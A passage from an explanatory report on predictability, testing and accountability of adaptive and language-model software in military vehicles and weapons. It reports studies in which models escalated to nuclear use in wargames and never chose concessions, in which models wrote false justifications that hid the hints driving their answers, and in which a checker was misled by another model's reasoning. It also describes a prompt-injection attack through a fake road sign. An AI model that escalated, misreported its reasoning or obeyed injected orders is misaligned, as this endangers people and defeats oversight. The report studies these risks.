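Some of the 30 rules need only a count or a comparison, but others call for judgement. One forbids redeploying every machine "unless a confirmed threat requires it", and another requires defensive monitoring when somebody's intent is ambiguous. A programmer would struggle to write either rule as a condition, but a language model can at least try to apply them to a given situation.

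The team tried four small models on ten orders, ranging from "Hold all positions" to a possible breach at one gate. They gave each result a "hybrid" score, which was the judge's overall verdict, and a "strict" score, which required every action and rule to be exactly right. Gemma, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, passed all ten orders on both scores. Llama 3.1 passed eight on the hybrid score and seven on the strict one. Qwen 2.5 failed every order that involved an unknown vehicle, several events at once or a deliberate breach of the rules.

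Ten orders are too few to establish reliability. A system that fails on one order in four would pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Solanki and colleagues also compared the four models only with each other, not with a version that lacked the retrieved rules or the judge, so the results don't show how much either helped.

Retrieval can miss the rule that matters. Part of the matching score is the number of words that the order and a rule share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The order to send everything to the east gate has eight words, and the rule about covering each gate has eleven different ones. They share "all", "to" and "gate", which gives 3/16, or 0.19. The rule "Avoid movement that leaves gates uncovered" is just as relevant but scores zero if the program counts "gate" and "gates" as different words. The critical rule that an operator's instructions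 cannot override safety also scores zero. With only 30 short rules, the designers could put all of them in every prompt, though the program would run somewhat slower. An army's full set of orders, treaties and procedures would be harder to fit in a prompt.

The judge is the same model with a different prompt, so it is less independent than its name suggests. If the model misreads "confirmed threat" when it plans, it may misread it again when it checks, as two Patriot radars of the same design made the same mistake about one aircraft. The judge also produces the hybrid score, so the model is partly scoring its own work. Ordinary code would be a better check for any rule it can express. A few lines could count the machines at each gate and reject any plan that leaves a gate empty, and the judge could check the remaining rules.

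The system took an average of 4.2 seconds with Gemma and 6.8 with Qwen to get from order to completed action, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. A resupply vehicle at 30 km/h would travel 35 to 57 metres in that time. This is fast enough for deciding whether to wait for a signal, but far too slow for braking. Solanki and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. They warn that an attacker might slip instructions into the model's input or corrupt the stored rules. For example, if a vehicle reads signs with its camera, an attacker could put up a sign beside the track with a false order to return to the depot.

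### Asking the same question again

A language model may give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, whereas a programmed response is the same every time its condition is met. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this in a military setting. It tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by international-relations experts. Changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model received every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

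In scenarios about escalation, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. Answers were more consistent on other subjects. On whether a state should build nuclear weapons, they matched for 99 per cent of prompts, and nearly every answer was no.

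Low agreement can hide a clear preference. If a model chooses to carry on in 70 per cent of runs and to turn back in the rest, five runs will all agree only 17 per cent of the time, but the majority will favour carrying on 84 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes the choice steadier, though it takes five times the computing. Developers can also remove the randomness by having the model always pick its most probable next word, as Ravichandran and colleagues did. Neither method ensures a good choice. Gemini, for example, was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

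Removing randomness doesn't help much when the prompt changes. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose earlier work the benchmark builds on, found that rewording a crisis prompt could change a model's decision. In the benchmark, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by up to 8 percentage points, when the prompt included sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Changing the country had a larger effect, with a rate across all models of 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

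The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether officers would be steadier than the models. It also restricts the models to a fixed list of options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation cases, and then usually combined listed options or attached conditions to one. A vehicle's model might likewise choose to wait ten minutes and then carry on, if its designers allowed answers outside the list.

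### Simulated crises and deadlines

Studies in 2024 found that language models tended to escalate in simple wargames and were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with the models of early 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

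Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but they never chose any of them and at most became less violent.

The result most relevant to the resupply vehicle is that GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in one in six of its games without a deadline and in every game that had one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may account for part of the difference. The games also had winners and losers, which rewards boldness. But an order to deliver blood "by 15:00" also sets a deadline, and it might lead a model to accept risks that it would refuse if the order just asked for the blood as soon as possible. Testers could check this by giving the model the same map,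 threat and cargo with and without the deadline.

### Planning staffs

So far, armed forces have mostly used language models in headquarters, where people can check the output. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* reports that the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its AI platform in August 2026 for planning and logistics. A month earlier, soldiers at a large exercise in California tried COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says that communicating intent to machines remains a major difficulty. COA-GPT's designers let officers draw on a shared map as well as write, which suggests that ordinary language alone is not always the best way to give an order.

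The most impressive figures come from a 2025 US Air Force experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports that the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of them were workable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable. Henley does not say whether the tool was a language model. War on the Rocks adds that the tool's maker had cleaned and organised the data beforehand. A vehicle that has just lost its signal would have no one to do this. One participating officer described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good place to start.

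Starting from a machine's plan also carries a risk. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a system running GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, yet one member still defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. On an uncrewed vehicle, nobody would be there to defer to the plan or notice the flaw.

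Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much broader conclusion from another exercise, in which students planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan, which Wilcox and Metcalf take as evidence that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. If they are right, the main argument for using language models fails. But one omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence about all such systems, particularly when the students left out the same thing, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

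### Written reasons as a record

Unlike most learned policies, a language model can write down its reasons. After the resupply vehicle turned back, an investigator might read, "Signal lost where the map predicts good reception; jamming likely; possible ambush." Hu and colleagues offer such text as an explanation, though they note its known weaknesses. The main weakness is that the text may not reflect what actually produced the choice.

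*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, summarises evidence on whether language models' explanations reflect how they reached their answers. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

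Those models are old, but newer ones are not clearly better in this respect. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Written reasons can mislead a checker. Exame describes a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why it did worse, and in other tests reading the reasoning helped. For a design like the checkpoint system, it would be worth testing whether the judge does better without the planner's reasons.

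Supporters of language models reply that human explanations are imperfect too. The crew of the Vincennes reported a descent that their own instruments contradicted. Armies accept officers' accounts of their decisions as evidence, but check them against other evidence and don't assume they are complete. They could treat a model's explanations the same way.

Investigators can also put a model back in the same situation and change one fact, which they cannot do with an officer. If they have kept the exact model, the prompt and the sensor readings, they can run the decision 100 times with blood aboard and 100 times with water. If the vehicle carries on in 90 of the runs with blood and 20 of those with water, the cargo clearly affected the choice, whether or not it appears in the written reasons.

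## Whether adaptive software can be predictable enough

Repeating a language model's decision many times can show whether the cargo affects that decision, but not how the vehicle will behave in a situation nobody has tested. Before departure, a commander must decide whether she can predict the vehicle's behavior well enough to send it.

How predictable adaptive software must be depends on whether people need to foresee each action, as a medic walking beside an evacuation vehicle does, or only need to be sure that certain outcomes won't happen.

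Reid, the Australian defence scientist who is sceptical of prediction, favours ruling out particular outcomes, arguing that "only what we can rule out is universal". A vehicle's behaviour depends on circumstances, but a vehicle without a gun cannot shoot anybody under any conditions. He would first guard against failures that a force could not survive, then take risks whose losses it could bear. A commander who followed this advice might send a cheap vehicle carrying water down an uncertain track, but not one carrying the post's only supply of blood.

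People who want to predict each action reply that a list of forbidden outcomes includes only those someone thought of. Under each of the five views, people rely on something different.

| View | What people can foresee | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, with judgement left to people | The response to each listed condition | What the operator will decide |
| Richer rules | The available checks, goals and actions | Which plan the software will assemble |
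| Purpose with limits of authority | Which outcomes the limits forbid | The method, and how the machine reads an ambiguous order |
| Learned behaviour inside verified limits | Which measurable limits the monitor enforces | Every choice within those limits |
| Language models | The options that other software offers the model | Which option it picks, and whether rewording would change it |

Fixed rules make the software easy to predict, but the operation as a whole is less predictable because two good officers may make different decisions and a crew under stress may misread its screens.

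### What successful tests establish

Suppose the resupply vehicle makes 3,000 independent test trips without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. For any large number n of trips without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

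A round trip of 12 kilometres at 30 km/h takes 24 minutes, so stronger claims soon need more driving than anyone can do.

| Trips without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Non-stop driving for one vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 137 years |

Fifty vehicles making two trips a day complete 3,000 trips a month, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 trips would mean about three failures a month. An army could accept that if a failure meant a late water delivery, but not if it meant driving over a person.

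The trips must also be independent. If testers make 100 trips a day for 30 days, and failures come mainly from weather that lasts all day, they have closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the bound is about 1 in 10. Testers must measure the right thing, too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A vehicle might recognise 99 per cent of obstacles in a set of photographs and still deliver late if the obstacles it misses are common on its track.

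### How test results go out of date

The bound applies only to conditions like those of the tests. Suppose the vehicle fails on one in five trips through thick dust and never otherwise, and only three of the 3,000 test trips are dusty. The vehicle then has a 51 per cent chance of passing every test. If the army sends it to a desert where half the trips are dusty, it will fail on one trip in ten, 100 times the upper bound.

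An opponent can cause such a change on purpose. Suppose the vehicle mistakes a certain pattern of planks for a ditch, and meets that pattern by chance on one trip in 100,000. Testing it on 3,000 random trips has a 97 per cent chance of missing the weakness. An opponent who discovers it can lay the planks every day. The risk then depends on how quickly the opponent finds such weaknesses, which random trips don't measure.

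A software update weakens the inference too, because the 3,000 trips tested the old version. Some Australian officers want updates within 48 hours of noticing a change in the enemy's methods. To repeat 3,000 trips in that time, the army would need 25 vehicles driving without a break. If the software uses readable rules, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one branch, such as the tilt check on a bridge, and repeat only the tests that use that branch. Retraining a neural network, though, may change its response to any input.

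Software that learns in the field is even harder to test. If each vehicle's software changes between trips, two vehicles with different experiences will run different software. Tests of one then no longer count as tests of the other, and neither runs exactly what testers approved. An army can avoid this by collecting data in the field but keeping the software fixed until engineers have retrained and retested it. The vehicle can still replan during a mission, but it can't learn from an unfamiliar tactic until the next version arrives.

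### Limits on where a result applies

Engineers can write down the conditions for which they have evidence, such as daylight, dry ground and little dust. Makers of self-driving cars call this set of conditions an operational design domain. Defining it shortens the tests and lets the commander see where the figure of 1 in 1,000 applies.

In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it detected five buses, it would have a 41 per cent chance of attacking at least one. Like Wood with his anti-tank weapon, Trumbull would compensate by limiting the drone's use. He would send it at night, when children are unlikely to be aboard, and program it to stay 500 feet from schools,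 where buses usually park. He argues that the law requires reasonable judgements in good faith, not certainty.

Part of the evidence for using the drone is therefore about where buses go at night, which an officer can check without understanding a neural network. That evidence is worthless if someone uses the buses to evacuate a town one night.

A machine can also end up outside the conditions it was tested in without anyone deciding to put it there. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. American policy leaves it unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. Even if they may, finding single tanks under trees is a different task from recognising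 a formation in the open, and testing the drones on one gives little evidence of how they will perform on the other.

A limit helps only if somebody can tell when conditions have crossed it. The resupply vehicle can measure light and slope, but it cannot detect whether an opponent has been studying it.

### Simulation and searches for failures

Simulators make it practical to test software over millions of trips, but the resulting failure rate measures performance only in simulated conditions. If simulated dust doesn't scatter laser pulses as real dust does, three million simulated trips without a failure are little evidence of how the software will perform in a real desert.

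Reid objects that simulators typically look realistic while excluding the unexpected. He would give up some realism for unpredictability by letting several programs interact until they produce situations nobody scripted. Such a simulator would be good at finding failures, each of which engineers could then restage on a real track, but poor at estimating how often they happen.

Testers can also search for failures directly. Suppose the vehicle fails whenever the dust exceeds some unknown level on a scale from 0 to 100. They try 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Seven tests locate the threshold to within one point, whereas 3,000 ordinary trips might include hardly any thick dust. But the search doesn't show how often the vehicle would fail on ordinary trips, because the testers chose hard cases. It also becomes much slower when a failure requires several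 conditions at once, and a poor search may miss failures entirely.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Tests can't cover every situation, so engineers have tried to build software that detects when it is in one that wasn't tested. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, worked on this. Evaluators made unannounced changes to a game or simulated world, then scored how soon the software detected them, how often it raised false alarms and how well it performed afterwards. They scored these separately because software may detect a change and still not respond well to it.

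In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading a good test record can be. In their simulation, a vehicle had to come within two units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps, without hitting barriers two units beyond it. The vehicle knew its own position but received noisy estimates of the waypoint's. The researchers then added a constant error to those estimates and calculated their confidence that the model built in the original conditions still described the new ones.

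| Added error | Successful runs out of 1,000 | Confidence that the model still applied |
|---|---|---|
| None (four sets of runs) | 1,000 each time | 65 to 78% |
| 2.45 units | 505 | 0% |
| 2.60 units | 263 | 0% |
| 2.80 units | 92 | 0% |
| 3.00 units | 25 | 0% |

The software succeeded in all 1,000 runs, which justified 99 per cent confidence that its success rate was at least 99.47 per cent. But with an error of 3 units, the same software failed almost every time.

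The confidence figure separated all ten shifted cases from the four ordinary ones, but the test was easy because Peper and colleagues left out errors between 0 and 2.45 units, which they could not clearly classify. They counted a case as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below 58 per cent, the minimum their model guaranteed in the original conditions. A vehicle that failed on a third of its runs could therefore have been left out of the test.

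The check also needed about 1,000 runs in the new conditions. It could help an army decide whether to move a vehicle from a wet valley to a desert, but it can't detect a jammer that the vehicle is about to encounter. Because the check used the median confidence over all locations, a change that affected fewer than half of the locations might barely alter the result.

The guaranteed 58 per cent is far below the 1,000 successes out of 1,000 because the method assumes the worst behaviour consistent with the data. The guarantee also depends on how finely the researchers divide the map into squares. In one comparison, halving the width of the squares raised the guarantee from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent for the same vehicle.

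In a second experiment, a neural network estimated a car's position from pictures as the car tried to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues could guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance of success from two starting points, both close to the top and with the car already moving fast. In one sample picture, heavy visual noise raised the position error from 0.01 to 0.58 on a track 1.8 units long. Even this small problem needed a model with about 23,000 transitions, and the researchers call scale the method's most obvious limitation.

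Deception is also difficult for any detector because a spoofer tries to produce readings that look normal, whereas dust looks unusual. False alarms are another problem. A detector that raises one on every hundredth trip will send the vehicle into its fallback behaviour on 30 of 3,000 ordinary trips.

### What American guidance requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests, which examine whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Evaluators must keep a set of test data that the developers never receive and that shares nothing with the training data. This test set must include unfamiliar cases and allow for false inputs. Testers must also try to deceive the system and corrupt its data.

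Evaluators have to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it leaves its expected range, and whether users can recognise and react to surprises. After deployment, the services need to detect when incoming data drift from the earlier data. Programme managers must specify in advance what will trigger new tests.

The manual doesn't set a failure rate that every system must meet, so each programme has to define its own criteria. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. This leaves out many learned policies and all language models, the two kinds of software whose behaviour is hardest to foresee.

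Guidance for testing during development has a similar gap. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter their output. The guidebook leaves generative AI to later editions and treats hand-written rules as "just software", for which ordinary test methods suffice.

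In goal reasoning, a planner can combine readable rules into a plan that no tester has seen. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is useful here because it covers complex rules as well as machine learning. Its recommended methods include runtime assurance, adversarial testing, continued testing after deployment, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments that tie each claim to its evidence. An assurance case for the claim that the resupply vehicle will stay in its corridor might cite braking tests, measured position errors and trials under jamming. If nobody has run the jamming trials, a reader can see which part of the argument lacks evidence.

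Practice is less thorough. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review in which the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. A plan to retest software when conditions change depends on that monitoring. The sample is small, though, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

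The Pentagon last updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

Officials want faster approvals. A September memo, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, forbids the services to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable when drones are already attacking a base. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a material change. If the enemy starts using decoys, the system and its use are the same on paper, but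 the old tests may no longer apply.

Project Agincourt is the Pentagon's new effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its leaders write that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat tests systems against the real opponent, which no test range can do. Competitions, however, can reward luck. If 20 systems each have a 50 per cent chance of completing any task, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will complete five tasks out of five.

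### Predictability that helps an opponent

A commander may not want her vehicles to be predictable to an enemy. An enemy who knows that a vehicle stops for crates can stop it by leaving crates on the track. Some people therefore see unpredictability as an advantage of adaptive software.

Part of this argument is sound, and a simple game shows the size of the benefit. Suppose an opponent can ambush one of the two tracks each day, and an ambush always succeeds. When there is no ambush, the vehicle gets through 90 per cent of the time on the short track and 98 per cent on the long one. If it always takes the long track, an opponent who notices will stop every delivery. If it takes the short track with probability p, it delivers 0.9p of the time when the ambush is on the long track and 0.98(1 − p) of the time when the ambush is on the short one. These rates are equal when p is 0.52, so a vehicle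 that chooses at random with that probability delivers 47 per cent of the time wherever the opponent waits.

Choosing between the two tracks requires only a random number, without learning or judgement. The depot can draw the number the night before and tell the post which track to expect, so that the vehicle's own side knows its route but the enemy cannot predict it. Both tracks lie inside the corridor, and testers can try both in advance.

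Adaptive software may not be hard for an opponent to predict. A learned policy that is no longer updated can respond the same way every time it gets the same inputs, so an enemy who captures a vehicle can rehearse against it. Reid calls belief in certainty the basis of military deception, and a long record of successful trips may encourage that belief.

Limits create a harder conflict, because an enemy who learns that a drone will never strike within 500 metres of a hospital can park a rocket launcher there. Keeping the limit secret might help for a while, but the people in the hospital are safe only if the drone keeps to it every time. An army should want its opponent to know about some other limits. For example, a drone boat that visibly keeps its distance from other ships is less likely to start a fight by accident.

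### Trials that could change minds

One field experiment could test all five views. Engineers would build five versions of the resupply vehicle, all assigned the same corridor and the same list of forbidden outcomes. An independent team would get copies of the software and a month to invent surprises, and would keep them secret from the designers. Before each trial, operators would write down what they expected the vehicle to do. If a version got through 300 independent trials without a forbidden outcome, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of forbidden outcomes would be about 1 in 100 for surprises of the kind this team invents.

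Supporters of fixed rules should soften their position if the adaptive versions delivered more often than the fixed version, broke no more limits, and did what operators expected about as often. If operators misjudged the adaptive versions and people nearby got hurt as a result, the case for fixed rules would be stronger.

Richer rules should be judged by the share of surprises that the software handled even though its developers had not listed the cause. If that share were close to zero, the richer rules would be just a longer table that still depended on developers foreseeing what to put in it.

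The team would test the view that software should act on a purpose by cutting the radio in half the trials. The officers who wrote the orders would then judge every choice the vehicle made on its own. If the vehicle often relaxed a limit the officers would have kept, supporters of this view should accept limits that stay fixed while the radio is out. If the vehicle kept to its limits but repeatedly failed to deliver blood for reasons the officers thought trivial, supporters of fixed limits should reconsider.

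Learned behaviour could fail while staying within its verified limits. The team would try to trigger the backup controller at will, and if it succeeded on most trips, a perfect safety record would help the post little.

For language models, the trial would need to compare the model with people. The team would describe each situation in 20 wordings, then give all of them to the model and a different one to each of 20 officers. If the model's choices varied more than the officers' did, armies would have good reason to confine it to giving advice. If they varied less, and officers who didn't know who had made each choice rated the model's at least as highly, inconsistency would no longer be a good reason to prefer a person.

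## Who answers for what adaptive software does

Even if software chose as well as an officer, an army might still prefer the officer, because a court can question and punish a person. Accountability requires that people can identify who must answer for an outcome and reconstruct why it happened.

Both are easy with the five-mode resupply vehicle, because somebody wrote each of its responses. But if a learned policy turns the vehicle back while it is carrying blood and a soldier dies, nobody chose that response. Engineers set the reward and the simulated trips, testers designed the trials, an official accepted the results and a commander sent the vehicle out. All of them can truthfully say they didn't expect it to turn back there.

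### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in 2004, argued that it is unfair to blame the makers of a learning machine for behaviour they could neither predict nor control, and that nobody else is a better candidate for blame.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) applies a similar argument to a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Experimental AI on a commercial Nvidia chip steered the drone, with no link to a person. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The operators had selected a type of target but no particular victim, so Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths.

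International criminal law usually requires intent. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. If a commander knows that a type of drone hits civilians on one mission in ten, then before any single mission she is aware only that it might hit civilians, which is probably less than the statute requires. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own decisions.

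The opposing view is that existing law already covers those decisions. Whoever launches a drone answers for the launch and for the precautions taken beforehand, just as an artillery crew answers for its fire without selecting a particular victim. In the July case, somebody chose a petrol station, where civilians are likely to be, as the target for a drone that nobody could recall. A prosecutor could examine that choice without knowing what the software calculated. In an earlier attack near Bakhmut, ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of it, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Someone who launches drones knowing that can hardly disclaim responsibility for whoever is in the area.

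Officials further up the chain of command may know more about the consequences than the person who launches one drone. If an official approves 100 missions with the drone that hits civilians one time in ten, the chance that none of them hits civilians is about 1 in 38,000. The official therefore cannot call the deaths unforeseeable, though this alone doesn't make the official a criminal, because the law tolerates incidental harm to civilians that isn't excessive.

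In a long chain of responsibility, each person can blame someone else. The engineer can say that the resupply vehicle passed its tests, the tester that the commander used it in untested conditions, and the commander that an official had approved it. An army can limit this by assigning each decision to a named person in advance, as Devitt's advance control directives would. The chief engineer might answer for whether training included losing the signal while carrying urgent cargo, the test director for stating which conditions the tests covered, and the commander for staying within them.

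If all three did their jobs and the vehicle still turned back, perhaps no one is guilty. That happens with human decisions too. People made every important decision aboard the Vincennes, and the Pentagon cleared the crew. The army can still compensate the family, explain what happened and correct the software.

A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can prove an individual's intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. Enforcement is harder. Russia is unlikely to hand over the people who launched the July drone, and would be no more likely to if they had fired an ordinary missile.

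### A tank formation that scatters

The situation can change after a person has clearly approved an attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade commander approves an attack on one tank formation, but it has scattered by the time her drones arrive.

American policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The policy gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example, but does not state how precisely an order must define a group. According to Just Security, having drones search for the tanks one by one arguably breaks the chain of human judgement. If the drones then violate the law, it is unclear whether the commander would answer for it.

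A tank driving across country at 30 km/h covers 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes after the sighting, so the drones might have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres to find the ten tanks. If the circle also contains 30 other armoured vehicles, including tanks from other units and a few armoured ambulances, a vehicle the drones come across at random has only a one in four chance of belonging to the formation.

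Whether the approval still holds depends on what the commander approved. If she meant those ten tanks, the drones may attack only vehicles that somebody has tracked since the sighting. If she meant any tank inside a stated area until a stated time, the drones may search, but they would then be selecting targets themselves, which would make them autonomous weapons under the US Department of Defense's directive. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. A brigade commander cannot replace those approvals by interpreting her own order broadly.

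Her approval also rested on a judgement about civilian harm, which she made for tanks in an open field. An enemy tank is generally a lawful target whether or not it is in formation. But if one of those tanks has since parked beside a clinic, somebody has to weigh the harm again, even if a drone has followed it continuously and its identity is certain.

The directive partly settles who should decide. A weapon must finish its attack within a time, area and other limits consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. So the drones should ask an operator if the link works. If an opponent is jamming it, they should stop unless the commander has already decided the case. She could easily have decided it in advance, since tanks often scatter when they expect an attack. Her order might add, "If they disperse, attack only tanks you have tracked without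 a break, stay out of the village, and return at 14:30." With these limits, some drones will come back unused and some tanks will survive to fight the next day.

### What a useful record contains

Investigators can assign responsibility only if they know what happened. The table shows a record for an adaptive resupply vehicle that lost its signal 400 metres short of the post and turned back, still carrying the blood it was meant to deliver.

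| Part of the record | Invented entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Last signal at 14:07:00; map predicts good reception; cargo field blank | Did the software have the facts it needed? |
| Software version | Planner 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of its files | Did this version pass the tests? |
| Active rules and limits | Two-kilometre corridor; 30 km/h; may carry on or turn back without a signal | Was the vehicle allowed to do this? |
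| Options rejected | Carry on: −10 points, against 0 for turning back | How close was the choice, and what decided it? |
| Human approvals | Duty officer approved the trip at 13:20 after two minutes' review | Who accepted the risk, and on what information? |

The blank cargo field is important because it shows that the software had no record of the vehicle carrying blood. The investigation can therefore turn to whoever loaded the vehicle, or to whoever designed a form that people could submit incomplete.

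An officer's approval is good evidence of judgement only if the officer had the time and information to refuse. The record should therefore include what was on the officer's screen and for how long, particularly as people tend to defer to automated advice. If a language model made the choice, the record should also include whatever investigators need to rerun the decision, since the model's written reasons may mislead them.

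A vehicle that comes home can easily store video of its trip. At five megabits per second, a 24-minute trip produces about 900 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Recovering records from drones that explode is harder. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies behind enemy lines under jamming, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even after the strike. This is the strongest part of his argument because it applies even if the law is clear about who is responsible.

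Before launch, an army can record the software version, the target category, the limits and the approvals. Only the inputs and the rejected options need to come from the drone, which might send a short summary to a companion drone before impact. If it can't, a commander could restrict the drone to places where a mistake would do little harm, such as an empty plain.

The Pentagon now requires some of these records. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code. Developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. These rules would help an investigator find out who approved planner 4.2, but not why it turned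 back at 14:07, because they cover how teams make software.

In *Auditable Policies for Autonomous Systems* (2015), the American engineer Thomas Keeley argued that people should write a machine's judgement as an explicit policy that weighs the factors for and against each action, so that investigators can trace how the machine reached a decision. He also developed a commercial technology for writing such policies.

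A policy of this kind for the resupply vehicle might score the option of carrying on by adding 40 points for urgent cargo and 20 for being close to the post, then subtracting 35 for suspected jamming and 5 for a worn battery. The total is 20, so the vehicle carries on. If the cargo field is blank, the policy defaults to ordinary cargo, which adds 10 points instead of 40. The total falls to −10 and the vehicle turns back. An investigator can see at once that the blank field changed the outcome.

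Such a policy makes it easy to find out who set the weights and whether the machine followed them, but not whether 35 points was a sensible penalty for suspected jamming. If a neural network estimates the chance of jamming, the audit can show how much that estimate counted without showing how the network produced it.

### American policy since 2023

The United States has the most detailed public policy on who must approve autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, set the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

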